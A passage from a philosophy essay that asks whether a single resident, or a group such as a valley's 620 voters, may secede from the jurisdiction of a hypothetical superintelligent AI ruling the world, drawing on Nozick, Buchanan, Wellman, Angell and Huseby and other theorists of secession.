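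The agency could instead let independents enforce their rights and punish them only after they make a mistake, but by then a wrongly accused client may be badly injured or dead. Nozick therefore asks whether the agency may stop an independent because of the risk she poses, before anyone knows whether she is right about the facts.

Nozick thinks others may sometimes stop an independent from punishing people, partly because of the fear that risky acts cause. He points out that if people could do anything provided they compensated their victims, everybody would be frightened. If someone told you that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month worrying, and nobody would pay the people who worried but were never attacked. Nozick thinks others may also stop an independent who punished someone only once every ten years, and so frightened hardly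 anyone, if she decides guilt by consulting tea leaves or if nobody knows whether her method is reliable.

Nozick's example of compensation is an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anybody, and in a society built around cars the ban takes away something important that almost everyone else has. The people who gain safety from the ban owe him enough to make up for being worse placed than other people, for instance the cost of taxis, but not everything he would have gained by driving. They owe nothing to a man whom they prevent from playing Russian roulette on passers-by, since that isn't part of a normal life.

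Nozick thinks someone may have a right to forbid an act on condition that she compensates the person she disadvantages by forbidding it. This is his reply to the obvious objection that the others either have a right to forbid the activity, and so owe nothing, or have no such right and should allow it.

Under the principle, the agency may forbid the independent to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Without compensation, that would leave her defenceless against them. The cheapest way to compensate her is to protect her in her disputes with clients, and an agency that does this for all the independents in its territory has become a minimal state. Nozick doesn't think it has to police quarrels between independents. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) summarises the argument that private enforcement would expose everyone nearby to open conflict, or to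 the fear of it, so prohibiting it is morally necessary, but the people who lose by the prohibition must be compensated.

A person who withdraws without moving can run her own affairs, and nobody has made her join. But if nearly everyone she meets is a client, she has lost the power to judge nearly every dispute she will have, and that power distinguished her from a foreign resident.

Helga Varden argues in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* (2009) that Nozick's answer fails because compensation can't remedy the infringement of the procedural rights of people who never consented. Money for a taxi replaces much of what the epileptic lost, but it is much less clear that a service can replace the right to judge, particularly for someone who withdrew because she didn't want this agency to judge her.

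An article in Mises Wire makes another criticism: if winning most conflicts draws ever more customers to one agency, everyone should eventually join, but Nozick's argument requires a substantial number of independents to remain outside. This is a problem for his account of how states arise, but it matters less for the valley, where the resident starts inside the jurisdiction and is trying to leave.

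### When the protector is a superintelligence

Nozick was writing about firms that grow by attracting customers, so applying his argument to a superintelligence takes some inference, and part of it doesn't carry over. The powers of his agency are the sum of the rights that its clients have transferred to it, so if nobody hired the AI, it has no such powers. It might still have the much narrower authority, compared with world government, to stop people from using dangerous methods of punishment, since on Nozick's view anybody may do that in self-defence, and presumably for others who ask.

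In another respect, the AI fits Nozick's argument better than his own protective agency does. *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* objects that Nozick assumes boundaries without explaining how or why distance limits an agency's duties to people who aren't its clients. An authority that covers the whole Earth has no boundary to explain, but this also means that no independent would live far enough away for it to leave her alone.

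Spencer's outlaw stops paying the state and gives up its protection. Under a superintelligence she may be unable to give up protection. Suppose the AI stops would-be murderers wherever they are, and stops epidemics before they reach her street. To leave her unprotected, it would have to let her neighbours attack her while stopping them from attacking anyone else. That would be closer to permitting attacks on her than to ending a service, and no decent authority would do it. So she stays protected whatever she signs. Since she can't refuse the protection, it is hard to see how she could owe anything for it. But she doesn't get what she wanted either, because an AI that protects her house has to watch who approaches it.

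Nozick's form of compensation then fails, because he would compensate the disarmed independent with protection, which she already has and tried to refuse. To compensate her, the AI would have to offer something else, most naturally a guarantee that it will leave her alone inside her own house unless she endangers other people.

Nozick's test of risk also becomes too easy to satisfy. He counts a procedure as risky when it is more likely than another to punish an innocent person, so every human court would be risky compared with a competent superintelligence. The argument for stopping one woman from judging cases with tea leaves would apply equally to the courts of a new state founded by the 620, or of any human community that wanted to judge its own cases. Anyone who wants to avoid that result needs a fixed standard, such as the error rate of a reasonably good human court, and has to let people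 use any procedure that meets it, even when the AI's is better.

The cost of compensation would also no longer be a safeguard. Nozick observes that if a prohibition would harm those it restricts more than it benefits everyone else, the people who want it will be unable or unwilling to pay the compensation, and so won't impose it. An AI with enormous resources could pay the compensation for any prohibition it wanted, even one with hardly any benefit.

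A superintelligence, however, has less excuse than a human agency for disarming anybody. Nozick gave up on isolation because a human agency couldn't stop an independent from reaching across the boundary. An AI might be able to watch the edge of a single property and intercept anything dangerous that left it, without controlling what went on inside. If so, it could let the resident decide for herself about everything within her property. Under the Human Rights Committee's least-intrusive test, the AI should then prefer guarding the boundary to governing her generally.

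The exception would be dangers that nobody can detect from outside until it is too late. If a person who had withdrawn could make a deadly pathogen or a rival AI in her basement, the superintelligence would have a serious reason to look there. Even if an agreement listed what it may search for, she could not check that it was looking for nothing else.

Even with all this settled, she would have to leave home, and the road, the water main and every shop would be in the AI's jurisdiction. She would be in a weaker position than Nozick's trapped man, who might have more than one neighbour to bargain with. Rothbard suggested that small enclaves could contract for rights of access, but she could contract only with the AI, and if it could attach any condition it liked to her use of the road, it could govern her through those conditions. A right to withdraw without moving would be of little use unless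 it included passage on the same terms as everyone else's.

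## Why theories of secession give the right to groups

Nearly all philosophers who defend a right to secede give it to groups, but they disagree about which groups. On a remedial theory, a right to secede arises only from serious injustice. On an ascriptive theory, nations or similar peoples may secede because of the kind of group they are. On a plebiscitary theory, a regional majority able to govern itself may secede without having suffered any injustice. The AI has treated the valley well, so whether the 620 who voted to leave have a right to secede depends on which theory is right. All three theories give little support to a resident who wants to leave on her own, though not always for the same reason.

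### Victims of injustice

Remedial theorists treat secession, like revolution, as a last resort for people whose state has persistently wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a typical list of grounds based on the work of Allen Buchanan, the most prominent remedial theorist. A group may secede if its state commits large-scale and persistent violations of basic human rights, if the state unjustly took the territory of a legitimate state (as the Soviet Union took the Baltic republics), or in some cases if the state keeps breaking an agreement to let a minority govern itself. A stricter theorist would accept only the first ground. Even a group with one of these grievances has only a pro tanto right, which other considerations can outweigh.

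Nothing on Buchanan's list has happened in the valley, so the 620 have no right to secede under it. Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, would add a state's denial of internal self-determination, meaning self-government within the state's borders. That would help the 620 if the AI had refused to let the valley run its own affairs, provided the valley's people are a group entitled to self-government. An AI that overruled residents for their own good would commit a wrong that Buchanan's list doesn't clearly cover.

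If the AI wrongly imprisons one resident for ten years, it violates her basic rights persistently but not on a large scale. The other grounds for secession don't apply to her, because they concern a state's land and an agreement with a minority. She is entitled to release and compensation, but she would gain a right to secede only if the AI had also violated the basic rights of enough of her neighbours.

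Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, starts his account of the remedial theory of secession from the classical liberal view that governments exist to protect the rights of individuals, and that individuals may emigrate, resist or secede if their government systematically fails to do so. If the injuries are done to individuals, the theory needs to explain why only a group gets the remedy.

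One reason is probably that secession is a last resort, and a single victim usually has a less drastic remedy. A persecuted person can normally flee to another country without taking territory from anyone. Under a sole world authority she would have no other country to flee to, so secession would become her last resort much sooner.

The rest of the explanation concerns land. When a state has annexed another country, Buchanan compares secession to an owner taking back stolen property. A resident whose farm the AI had seized could similarly demand it back, but she would get it back as property under the AI's law, not as a separate country. But Buchanan doesn't always require an earlier title to the land. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, John Tomasi's review of Buchanan's 1991 book, describes the book's example of a group of Polish Jews who fought from 1941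 to 1945 to hold a sanctuary in German-occupied Poland. Buchanan thinks their need to avoid extermination gave them a claim to territory they would not otherwise have had.

Self-defence is a right that individuals have too. Numbers mattered in Poland partly because one fugitive could not have held any ground against an army. But a thousand people could not hold ground against a superintelligence either, so this reason for requiring a group disappears. (An AI that was persecuting people would presumably ignore their right to secede, but it would ignore a group's right as readily as an individual's.)

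Maguire (2022), in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, points out that people can also have good reason to leave a state that has not wronged them. He imagines a federation of three provinces whose middle province secedes, cutting the northern one off from the rest. The remaining state can no longer defend the north, and the north's economy depends on the province that left. Maguire thinks the northerners may secede too, because they could provide for themselves what their state no longer can. A competent superintelligence would not fail the valley like this. If it did, the claim to secede would belong to a region that could provide the missing goods, not to a single household, which can't organize its own collective defence.

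### Nations and peoples

Buchanan accepts that groups can have rights of their own. According to Seymour, Buchanan thinks cultural groups acquire moral value because individuals treat them as social goods, and that this entitles them to protection. Ascriptive theorists think some groups are valuable enough to their members to justify a right to independence.

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, give the classic argument. Rather than start by defining a nation, they ask what benefits self-government brings and which groups could receive them. They compare nations with groups that obviously have no right to self-determination, such as supporters of Tottenham Football Club or people who read fiction. A group with a serious claim has a culture that covers many important parts of life, including work, family and leisure. People who grow up in the group absorb that culture,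 which shapes the options they have and which of them they can enjoy. Members belong partly because other members recognize them as belonging, whereas anybody can become a fiction reader by reading a novel. Membership is also one of the main ways people identify one another.

These features connect the group's prosperity with the well-being of individuals, a connection central to Margalit and Raz's case. They value self-government only for what it does for people. The right still belongs to the group because the culture it protects is shared.

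A single person can't qualify, since she has no other members to recognize her. Margalit and Raz know that some people reject the culture they grew up in and others belong to no such group. They regard these cases as anomalies that don't undermine the general connection. That may be true, but it doesn't help the people in those cases. The 620 people who voted one way in the referendum might not qualify either, since they may share their whole culture with the 380 who voted the other way, or with millions of people outside the valley.

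Margalit and Raz also limit their argument to a world of states and of ethnic, national and tribal groups, for as long as such a world lasts. Their conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to a world with one ruler. People would presumably still depend on their cultures, but a culture might be able to prosper without independence from a superintelligence if it had a guarantee that the AI would leave its language and customs alone.

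The British philosopher David Miller gives nations a central place for similar reasons. He defines a nation as a community held together by shared beliefs and mutual commitments, with its own history, territory and public culture. Such theories face the objection that other groups, particularly religious ones, can matter just as much to their members. *Self-Determination and Secession* (2023) answers that nations and religious groups differ qualitatively. Maguire argues that a religious identity is too narrow to be the basis of a state in which people of other faiths are equal citizens, so a religious group would wrong the minorities in its territory by seceding. He thinks a national identity can be broad enough to avoid this. His choice of nations therefore depends partly on how the new state would treat people who don't share its identity.

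Margaret Moore does not require the group to share a culture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, a political people shares a political identity, is willing and able to govern a territory it justly occupies, and has a history of cooperation. Such a people has a claim to govern itself there. This claim is not a full right, but it may be a pro tanto one. Her earlier article, *The Ethics of Secession and a Normative Theory of Nationalism*, defended national self-determination by appealing to the collective autonomy of groups, and criticized rival theorists for ignoring how nationalist politics actually works.

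Under the requirement of a shared history, a group's claim to secede could weaken simply because a superintelligence had ruled it for a long time. If the AI made all the important decisions for three generations, the valley's people might have hardly any experience of governing anything together, and they would then have a weaker claim than their grandparents had.

### Capable majorities

The plebiscitary theory that Wellman defends in *A Theory of Secession* gives the right to secede to any group whose departure would leave both the new state and the remainder able to perform the functions that justify having states, such as securing a just peace. Webb (2006) reports in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* that Wellman also requires the new state to be no less just or democratic. The 620 would need no common culture or grievance. If the valley could meet the three conditions,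 its majority could take it out of the AI's jurisdiction.

Wellman begins with freedom of association, on which he also bases the right to leave a country, and which seems to support giving each person a right to secede. Children in forced marriages wouldn't have freedom of association if they could divorce only abusive spouses, so it seems inadequate to let citizens leave only abusive states. But Wellman doesn't give the right to each person, because if political association worked like marriage, any citizen could leave at any time, alone if she liked, and live without a state.

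He rejects that result because he thinks a state can keep the peace only if its territory is contiguous, and it would be full of holes if it governed only those who agreed. Freedom of association therefore has to give way when the state's essential functions are at stake. Wellman thinks self-determination is still valuable, and should prevail wherever borders can move without interrupting those functions. That leaves room for regions to secede but apparently not for individuals. (How small a capable group could be is a further matter. Angell and Huseby, in *Secession and Political Capacity*, argue that plebiscitary theories permit much more than their defenders or critics have realized.)

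Wellman and the philosopher Andrew Altman later described the right to secede as "irreducibly collective", meaning that the group holds it and it isn't the sum of rights that members hold separately. This seems to conflict with their belief that only individuals ultimately matter. If nobody in the valley has an individual right to secede, whom does the AI wrong by refusing to let the valley go?

Altman and Wellman answer that the AI disrespects the members. Maguire separates two versions of this answer. In the first, people deserve respect for what they have achieved. A student who showed no deference to the economist Amartya Sen would fail to respect his accomplishments, though she wouldn't violate his autonomy. Citizens who together sustain a decent state have also achieved something, and an outsider who takes over that state disrespects them as its members. In the second, people deserve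 respect for what they can do. A law against women driving would insult competent women drivers, and a colonial power insults the people it rules by implying that they can't govern themselves.

If this is right, a person can complain only as a member of a group. If the valley had voted to stay, the resident who wanted to leave could not have complained that the group's ability was disrespected, because nobody would have refused the group anything. If the valley votes to leave and the AI forbids it, the AI apparently wrongs every member, including the 380 who voted to stay and got what they wanted.

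Critics doubt that the argument from respect works even for groups. Steven Weimer objects that members of a minority in a democracy already take part in governing a legitimate state, so refusing them a separate one doesn't deny that they can govern. Maguire thinks this defeats the argument from ability but not the argument from achievement, and he attacks the latter himself. He argues that the Scots can govern Scotland well partly because of British institutions and shared taxes, so the achievement belongs to all British citizens. He compares them to a team that wins the World Cup, whose players deserve honour together but whose defenders can't demand the same honour for themselves alone. He also notes that children, recent immigrants and people who take no part in politics have contributed little to the achievement, so it is hard to explain with this argument how an annexation would wrong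 them.

Under a superintelligence, Weimer's objection loses its force, because the AI's subjects don't govern anything. Maguire's objection gets stronger, because the valley's residents can claim little credit for its peace if an AI keeps it.

Whether the argument from ability survives depends on whether refusing to let the valley secede would insult its residents. The ban on women drivers is insulting because it singles out women. A state that banned all human drivers because machines killed far fewer pedestrians might be making a mistake, but it would not be treating any group of drivers as inferior to other people. An AI could likewise tell the valley that no human community could govern as well as it does. The residents might still resent being governed, but they would have to object to losing control, and an individual can want control for herself.

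### Deriving the group's right from its members

Other philosophers have tried to derive the group's right from the rights or interests of individuals, so the lone resident might expect more from them. Harry Beran comes closest to what she wants. He argues that all associations among sane adults, including the state, should be voluntary, and that the state should therefore permit secession wherever possible. Freeman summarizes his view as holding that any individual may leave a political community, and that the majority in any part of a state's territory may withdraw that part from the state.

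Beran uses property to get from the first right to the second, arguing that people with a right to the land they occupy may change who governs it. He bases that right on traditional homelands, on a community's need for land that it justly acquired, and on everyone's entitlement to a fair share of the habitable Earth. Freeman finds the link confused because Beran never fits these theories of property together or connects them with his individualist starting point. The fair-share theory would help the lone resident, since it would give her as good a title to a share of the Earth as any of the 620.

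Beran's other conditions considerably narrow the right his principle grants. Both the new state and the remaining one must be able to carry out a state's basic responsibilities. The new state also may not be an enclave. Any state that left a world government would be one, so taken literally this condition would forbid all such secessions.

Maguire thinks these conditions also undermine Beran's appeal to consent, because some people will find no viable state to join and will have to live under one they reject. He thinks what remains resembles the view of David Gauthier, another philosopher of secession, who gives each person only a "weak right" to associate with willing partners and avoid unwanted ones. People must coordinate their use of this right so that as many as possible end up in associations they want. Maguire replies that if someone could leave a club only when enough others left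 with her, we would say she had no right to leave. A weak right doesn't protect a resident who wants to leave alone, because satisfying her might leave more people dissatisfied.

Daniel Philpott starts from autonomy, which he understands as living by one's own reason. He thinks democracy makes people more autonomous by letting them shape the conditions they live under, and that self-determination makes them more autonomous still. In his example, once a people called the Utopians control their own affairs, their votes and representatives address their own concerns, and outsiders' voices no longer outweigh theirs. Buchanan objects that citizens of a democracy don't govern themselves, since a majority governs them. He adds that a large, decentralized state can offer more chances to participate than a small one.

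Buchanan's point about decentralization assumes a larger democracy in which people already participate. A superintelligence might not offer one, so the valley could gain much more from independence than the citizens of a liberal state would. But his point about majorities still applies, because the 620 would govern the valley and someone who opposed them would have no more control over her life than before. If autonomy is what matters, it isn't clear why only a region's majority should have the right to secede.

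Webb asks the related question of what liberal reason anyone could have for seceding from a liberal state. If people already have equal rights and can live as they choose, it is hard for a liberal to explain why it matters who governs them. The AI's defenders could ask the 620 the same question. The 620's best answer is probably Pettit's complaint about uncontrolled power, which one person could make just as well.

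Anna Stilz argues that coercion threatens people's autonomy when their political institutions don't reflect their own judgments about how and by whom they should be governed. As Maguire explains her view, a state must protect basic rights and reflect the shared will of its population. A territorial group that can't affirm its state has a claim to more autonomy if it could run just institutions of its own. Stilz thinks this will usually mean self-government within the state rather than secession. But a group too small or scattered to form a workable state doesn't undermine its current state's legitimacy by rejecting it.

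The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar idea, not yet worked out in detail, that permanent political minorities may have a right to secede. People who lose a vote in a democracy can hope to win the next one, but a group whose most basic values will always lose has no such hope. One person with unusual values can be as permanent a minority as any group, but philosophers discuss this, too, as a right of groups.

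Maguire's objection to Stilz ends up favouring the individual. He doubts that most people's political judgments are deep enough for their autonomy to depend on them, and cites polls of Americans in the mid-1980s. Between 63 and 65 per cent thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 20 to 25 per cent thought so about "welfare". He borrows David Enoch's contrast between two patients who refuse a blood transfusion, a Christian Scientist and someone afraid of needles. Forcing it on the Christian Scientist seems much worse, because her refusal comes from a commitment central to her life.

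If depth is what counts, we learn little from the size of a majority. Many of the 620 might have changed their vote if the ballot had been worded differently. The resident who will leave whatever the valley decides, at great personal sacrifice, is more like the Christian Scientist. If we take Maguire's objection seriously, an argument from autonomy would give her a stronger claim than it gives most of the 620.

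Eric Cavallero makes the most careful attempt to ground the group's right in individuals. He accepts that nobody has a right to live without a state, because some people's refusal to associate could leave others unable to protect their rights. But he thinks a state owes each person equal treatment, and that anyone it forces into an unwanted association is owed a special justification. Some preferences about association, such as whom to have to dinner, matter more than others, such as whom to serve in a restaurant. Cavallero thinks political preferences are weighty because states set the terms on which people pursue their plans in life. He would therefore settle borders by a series of referendums that count everyone's preference equally.

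Some people will still end up under a government they do not want. Cavallero grants that this is regrettable, but argues that their basic rights are secure and their preferences matter no more than anyone else's. On this account, any alternative they would prefer would either fail to protect everyone's basic rights or leave more people under a government they do not want.

Maguire replies that the choice of state often makes little difference. If Kent left the United Kingdom, it would probably be a similar liberal democracy, and its people could pursue their plans about as well in either state. This argument is persuasive for Kent, but much less so for a choice between human government and rule by a superintelligence.

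Cavallero's explanation works less well for a lone resident under an AI. Suppose the AI could exempt her house, guard its boundary and protect everyone's basic rights as well as before, without putting anyone else under a government they didn't want. Neither half of the explanation would then be true, and the AI would need some other justification for keeping her under its jurisdiction. Cavallero gives the right to secede only to groups that can sustain legitimate state institutions, but he requires everyone to live under a state because living outside one would endanger other people's rights. If an AI removed that danger, equal treatment would seem to favour letting her leave.

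### Whether the right could belong to one person

Buchanan thinks that ascribing the right to secede to individuals misunderstands what secession is. He defines it as a right "ascribed to a group" to act collectively for independence, including by taking territory. Restating it as a set of individual rights, so that each of the valley's 620 people has a right to take part in its decision to leave, still refers to the group, because the decision is that the valley's people secede. Buchanan concludes that if an individual right is one that a person can exercise independently, the right to secede is not an individual right.

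Buchanan's argument does show that taking part in a group's secession requires a group. It leaves open whether one person could have a right to take her own land out of the state, because he defines secession in a way that excludes this. He calls such people "individual independents" and finds the claim that they have this right intriguing.

A more detailed analysis of the right leaves the question open. Weltman (2018), in *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, adapts an account by the philosopher David Copp, on which a right to secede is a set of powers to change what others owe the group. The group can make it the case that others must not interfere as it creates a state, must treat that state as they are obliged to treat any other, and must not annex it. Each sentence still makes sense if the group has one member. What might rule her out is the word "state", and that depends on what a state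 has to be able to do. (The duty of equal treatment also assumes that other states exist. A sole world authority has no existing obligations to other states to take as a standard, so a right against it would have to spell out what the AI must and must not do.)

Tomasi replies to Buchanan with the example of marriage. A marriage cannot be described without mentioning a couple, but people can marry without any group right to marriage, because each person's right to choose a spouse is enough. In the same way, each resident could have a right to secede even if secession takes several people, and the 620 could decide to use that right together on the same day.

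This seems a successful answer to Buchanan's argument. Tomasi suspects that Buchanan's real worry is practical anyway. Buchanan joked that a chain like Rothbard's would end with "Everyman's yard his country". Tomasi expects few people to go that far, because leaving is hard and cooperation is useful. He also thinks the right is valuable even when people don't use it, because citizens who could have seceded but chose to stay become responsible for their part in their state. A superintelligence could make leaving very easy or extremely hard, and if leaving were extremely hard, it would mean little that everyone had stayed.

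But a marriage joins only people who have agreed to it, whereas the 620 take the 380 with them, along with their farms and the shared road, when they secede with the whole valley. If the 620 only exercised their individual rights together, they could take out just their own land. The AI would keep jurisdiction over the gaps between their plots, much like the Swiss cheese that Nozick described.

A group right to secede lets a majority include territory whose residents don't want to join. In Maguire's example, a dozen people live in a border region that a new state can't do without, perhaps for its resources or strategic position. If the right to secede belongs to individuals, those dozen can block everyone else's independence by refusing to join. He thinks theorists who care about collective self-determination should be reluctant to give them that veto.

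This is a valid reason for giving the right to groups, but it applies only to people who want to take territory where others live. A resident who wants to leave alone claims only her own land. If no family member at home disagrees, she overrules nobody, so she needs no majority to justify leaving.

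## Whether a group's right to secede extends to a single person

If a region may leave a state simply because its people want to and can govern themselves, a town can ask to leave the region, a street the town, and a single resident all of them. Spooner and Rothbard accepted this conclusion. Most philosophers of secession want to stop short of the individual, and whether they can depends on why they thought the region could leave.

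### Everyman's yard

An opponent of all secession can argue in reverse that, because sovereign back yards are absurd and a yard differs from a province only in size, provinces have no right to secede either. This is the objection behind Buchanan's joke about "Everyman's yard his country". As Tomasi notes in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, Buchanan replied that the objection assumes an unlimited right to secede, which he had never defended.

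Buchanan's limits mostly concern a group's reasons for leaving. A group that wants to secede to save its culture, for example, must meet five conditions. The culture must be in real danger, nothing less drastic must be able to save it, and it must meet minimum standards of justice. The group must not plan an illiberal state that denies people free exit, and neither the existing state nor anyone else may have a valid claim to the land. Buchanan gives no right to secede to a group that merely prefers to govern itself, even if it is a province of ten million people. His theory therefore has no such right to extend to a single person who would prefer to govern her own yard.

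He did take fragmentation seriously as an objection to the principle that every people is entitled to its own state. He thought the principle was either too vague to use, because "people" is ambiguous, or implausible, because modern states contain so many peoples that it would break them into pieces. Even that principle wouldn't give an individual the right to secede, though, since one person is not a people.

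Buchanan also thought that a constitution could include a right to secede but make it hard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions supermajorities and waiting periods as possible hurdles, and notes that Ethiopia's constitution requires both. A supermajority requirement would not stop a resident who wants to leave alone, because hers is the only vote. A waiting period could at least show whether she was serious.

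### Capacity as the stopping point

Plebiscitary theorists can't give Buchanan's answer, because they let a group secede without a grievance or an endangered culture. They still don't want the right to extend to a single person. Wellman's thesis, *Liberalism, Self-Determination, and Secession*, rejected consent as the basis of the state because it would permit unlimited secession.

In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), Altman and Wellman turn Wellman's condition that both states must be able to function into a test of political capacity. Each state must be able to protect the human rights of its members and respect those of outsiders. The human rights they mean are those in Articles 3 to 20 and 25 to 26 of the Universal Declaration, which include rights to life, liberty, health care and schooling. They leave out Article 21, on democratic government, because they don't think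 democracy is a human right. The list is a proxy for a simpler standard, that people should have good enough prospects of a decent life.

They expect this test to prevent what they call "hyper-balkanization", in which pockets of sovereign territory form inside a larger state. But they want a group to be large, wealthy, organized and contiguous only so that it can secure the benefits of government for everyone in its territory. If a tiny group could do this, its size would not disqualify it. How large a group needs to be also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that smaller states have become feasible as trade barriers have fallen and people have become less afraid of annexation.

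Angell and Huseby complain that Altman and Wellman never explain why a very small unit would fail the test of ability. It isn't clear whether "small" refers to the number of people, the amount of land or the shape of the border. In an article first published in 2020, Angell and Huseby argue that many tiny units would pass, including some with a single member. They assume throughout that the people concerned want to secede, so only ability is in question.

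They also distinguish having a moral right from being wise to act on it. Buchanan objects that a rule in international law allowing secession by plebiscite would destabilize the system of states and give governments a reason to centralize power and suppress minorities, presumably because a region that runs its own affairs could leave. Angell and Huseby reply that this bears on which laws to adopt, not on which rights people have. Altman and Wellman themselves say that the right "ought to give way" where it would endanger peace and human rights, but a right that gives way still exists. An individual might likewise have a right to secede that other considerations nearly always outweigh.

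### Other people's injustice

A small unit might be unable to protect its members, most obviously because somebody could invade it. If a state needs enough military strength to deter aggressors, only fairly large groups can pass the capacity test.

According to Angell and Huseby, Altman and Wellman can't use this reason, because they think a community that could run a legitimate state keeps its right to self-determination even when a stronger power violates that right by preventing it from doing so. Altman and Wellman also think an empire can't cancel a colony's right to secede by withholding the money the colony would need to show it can govern. Angell and Huseby compare this to women's right to liberation, which doesn't depend on men having already stopped oppressing them.

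They add that if injustice did count, a state could keep a province forever by threatening to poison its own citizens' drinking water if the province left. The test would forbid secession because it would leave behind a state that failed to protect its people. Giving the state a veto for making that threat would be absurd.

This seems right about invaders and blackmailers, but it's less clear how far it goes, because protecting people from wrongdoers is a large part of what governments do. Nobody would excuse a town for having no police on the ground that burglary is unjust. Angell and Huseby's principle doesn't excuse the town either, because it covers only injustice by outsiders, and some burglars live in the town. But everyone is an outsider to a woman living alone, so the principle excuses her from policing altogether. Altman and Wellman could answer that a capable government can cope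 with an ordinary amount of crime, whichever side of the border it comes from. They would then need to explain why it doesn't also have to cope with an ordinary amount of war.

### Money and neighbours in place of numbers

After setting aside armies, Angell and Huseby identify health care and education as the rights a small unit would find hardest to protect, because they need the most money and organization. Article 26 of the Declaration calls for free and compulsory elementary schooling, widely available technical and professional training, and higher education open to everyone on merit. It sets no standard of quality, so whether a small unit meets it depends partly on the standard one chooses.

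Aran is a mountain community of about 10,000 people in the Catalan Pyrenees that has its own language and opposes Catalan independence. If Catalonia seceded from Spain, Aran might want to secede from Catalonia. Aran's schools and clinics would presumably be worse than Catalonia's, but they could still be good enough. Angell and Huseby leave open whether Aran would have a right to secede until someone sets the standard for "good enough" and gathers the evidence.

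Some small places would pass whatever the standard, because a rich unit doesn't need many people. Monaco has roughly four times Aran's population on 1.95 square kilometres, compared with Aran's 633.5, and nobody doubts that it can provide its inhabitants with education and health care. Angell and Huseby also imagine that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, turns one of his American warehouses into a state called Amazonia, with a hundred friends and relatives as citizens. He can fly in tutors and surgeons, or fly the citizens to the best schools and hospitals in the world. A coastal village that sold licences to drill for oil under its seabed might manage something similar.

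A unit may not even need its own money. Baarle is a village where small pieces of Belgium lie inside the Netherlands, and still smaller pieces of the Netherlands lie inside those. Suppose the residents of these enclaves set up microstates, and the two countries were happy to go on educating and treating them. Their rights would be as secure as before. If nobody wanted to help Aran, it could join with other small places that each specialized in some branch of medicine or teaching, much as small states pool their defence. Its right to secede would then depend on its making such an agreement.

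Angell and Huseby argue that the United States' power to ruin a unit like Amazonia by closing the border and the airspace doesn't show that the unit has no capacity of its own. They say hardly any country is self-sufficient in medicines, although the United States and Japan come close, so a test of self-sufficiency would threaten the rights of many existing states. They also think that if other countries were willing to sell to Amazonia, a blockade would be interference, not just a refusal to help. It would resemble the empire's treatment of its colony, so it wouldn't count against Amazonia's capacity.

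It is hard to tell interference from a refusal to help when the seceding territory is an enclave. If citizens may turn newcomers away, as Wellman thinks, the United States may presumably keep Amazonians out of its hospitals and universities, and perhaps off its roads. Because the United States is Amazonia's only neighbour, a refusal that Wellman permits could do nearly as much damage as the blockade that Angell and Huseby condemn. Angell and Huseby's argument works better for Monaco because it has a coast.

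### The hermit

The last case in Angell and Huseby requires neither wealth nor help. A woman of ordinary means withdraws to a hermitage in the woods, where she has enough food and water and bothers nobody. Her state would have only one member to protect. She can't run a school, but she finished her education before she left, so she doesn't need one. She can't run a hospital either, but she may waive her right to health care, since liberals widely accept that a competent adult may refuse treatment, at least for diseases she can't pass on to others. As long as other states leave her alone, she passes the test.

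The state she wants to leave could try to prevent this by educating people only if they promised never to secede, but Angell and Huseby think it is wrong to attach such conditions to human rights and that the plan would defeat itself. They imagine Spain allowing Catalans freedom of expression only if they gave up on independence. The Catalans could refuse and wait. Once Spain silenced them, it would be violating some of its citizens' human rights, so it would lose its own right to self-determination and Catalonia could leave anyway.

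Any number of educated adults who are willing to do without health care could make the hermit's argument, and a state made up of such people could outlive its founders by admitting more of them. But a capable state must have existed earlier to educate them. Angell and Huseby point out that Altman and Wellman would regard a world without capable states as unjust and would want people to rebuild them, which would make hermits possible again.

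Angell and Huseby conclude that Altman and Wellman's plebiscitary theory collapses into a consent theory. Altman and Wellman describe the state as a nonconsensual association and the right to self-determination as irreducibly collective. But if any educated adult who waives health care may leave a perfectly just state whenever she likes, that state has authority over her only while she consents to it. The philosopher A. John Simmons had already argued that the theory would move towards consent if Altman and Wellman took past wrongs against peoples and persons more seriously. Angell and Huseby reach a similar conclusion without mentioning past wrongs, and without the requirement of significant size that Simmons seems to keep.

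The collapse is less complete than they suggest. A tenant on the fourth floor has no land to take with her, and a diabetic who can't buy insulin privately may be unwilling to waive anything. The state would still govern both without their consent. Under the other half of the capacity test, if so many people left that the state could no longer protect those who stayed, the next hermit would still have to remain, whereas Spooner would let her go too. So the theory makes consent decisive for people who can manage without the state and irrelevant for people who can't. That is an odd result for liberals, and perhaps a better reason to doubt the capacity test than the tiny countries it allows.

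Angell and Huseby explicitly assume that the hermit owns the hermitage and her sources of food and water. They leave aside how any claimant, large or small, acquires a right to a particular territory. They also add the condition that anyone who secedes must leave the remaining community with at least as many resources per person as she will have.

The argument depends heavily on its assumption about ownership. The owner of a farm in France can sell it or plant what she likes, but she can't exempt it from French criminal law. To get from owning land to governing it, the hermit needs a further premise, such as the Lockean one that governments acquire territory only through the consent of its owners. That premise already contains much of the consent theory the argument was meant to establish. Angell and Huseby could fairly answer that Catalonia's claim to a particular territory also needs to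 be explained. The problem is worse in the valley, because the resident presumably owns her house under the AI's own property law, and a sole world authority that can reassign land could leave her with no land to secede with.

They don't think sovereign hermits refute the plebiscitary theory. They think the reasons against annexing unwilling people are much the same as the reasons for letting them leave, and few people would want Spain to annex Catalonia if it were already independent and content. They also hope that small units would try new forms of political life, since modern rights-respecting states are rather alike. They accept that chaos would be a reason to limit secessions, but think people should still regret refusing a hermit, because they would be overriding a real claim.

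### Replies on behalf of the group

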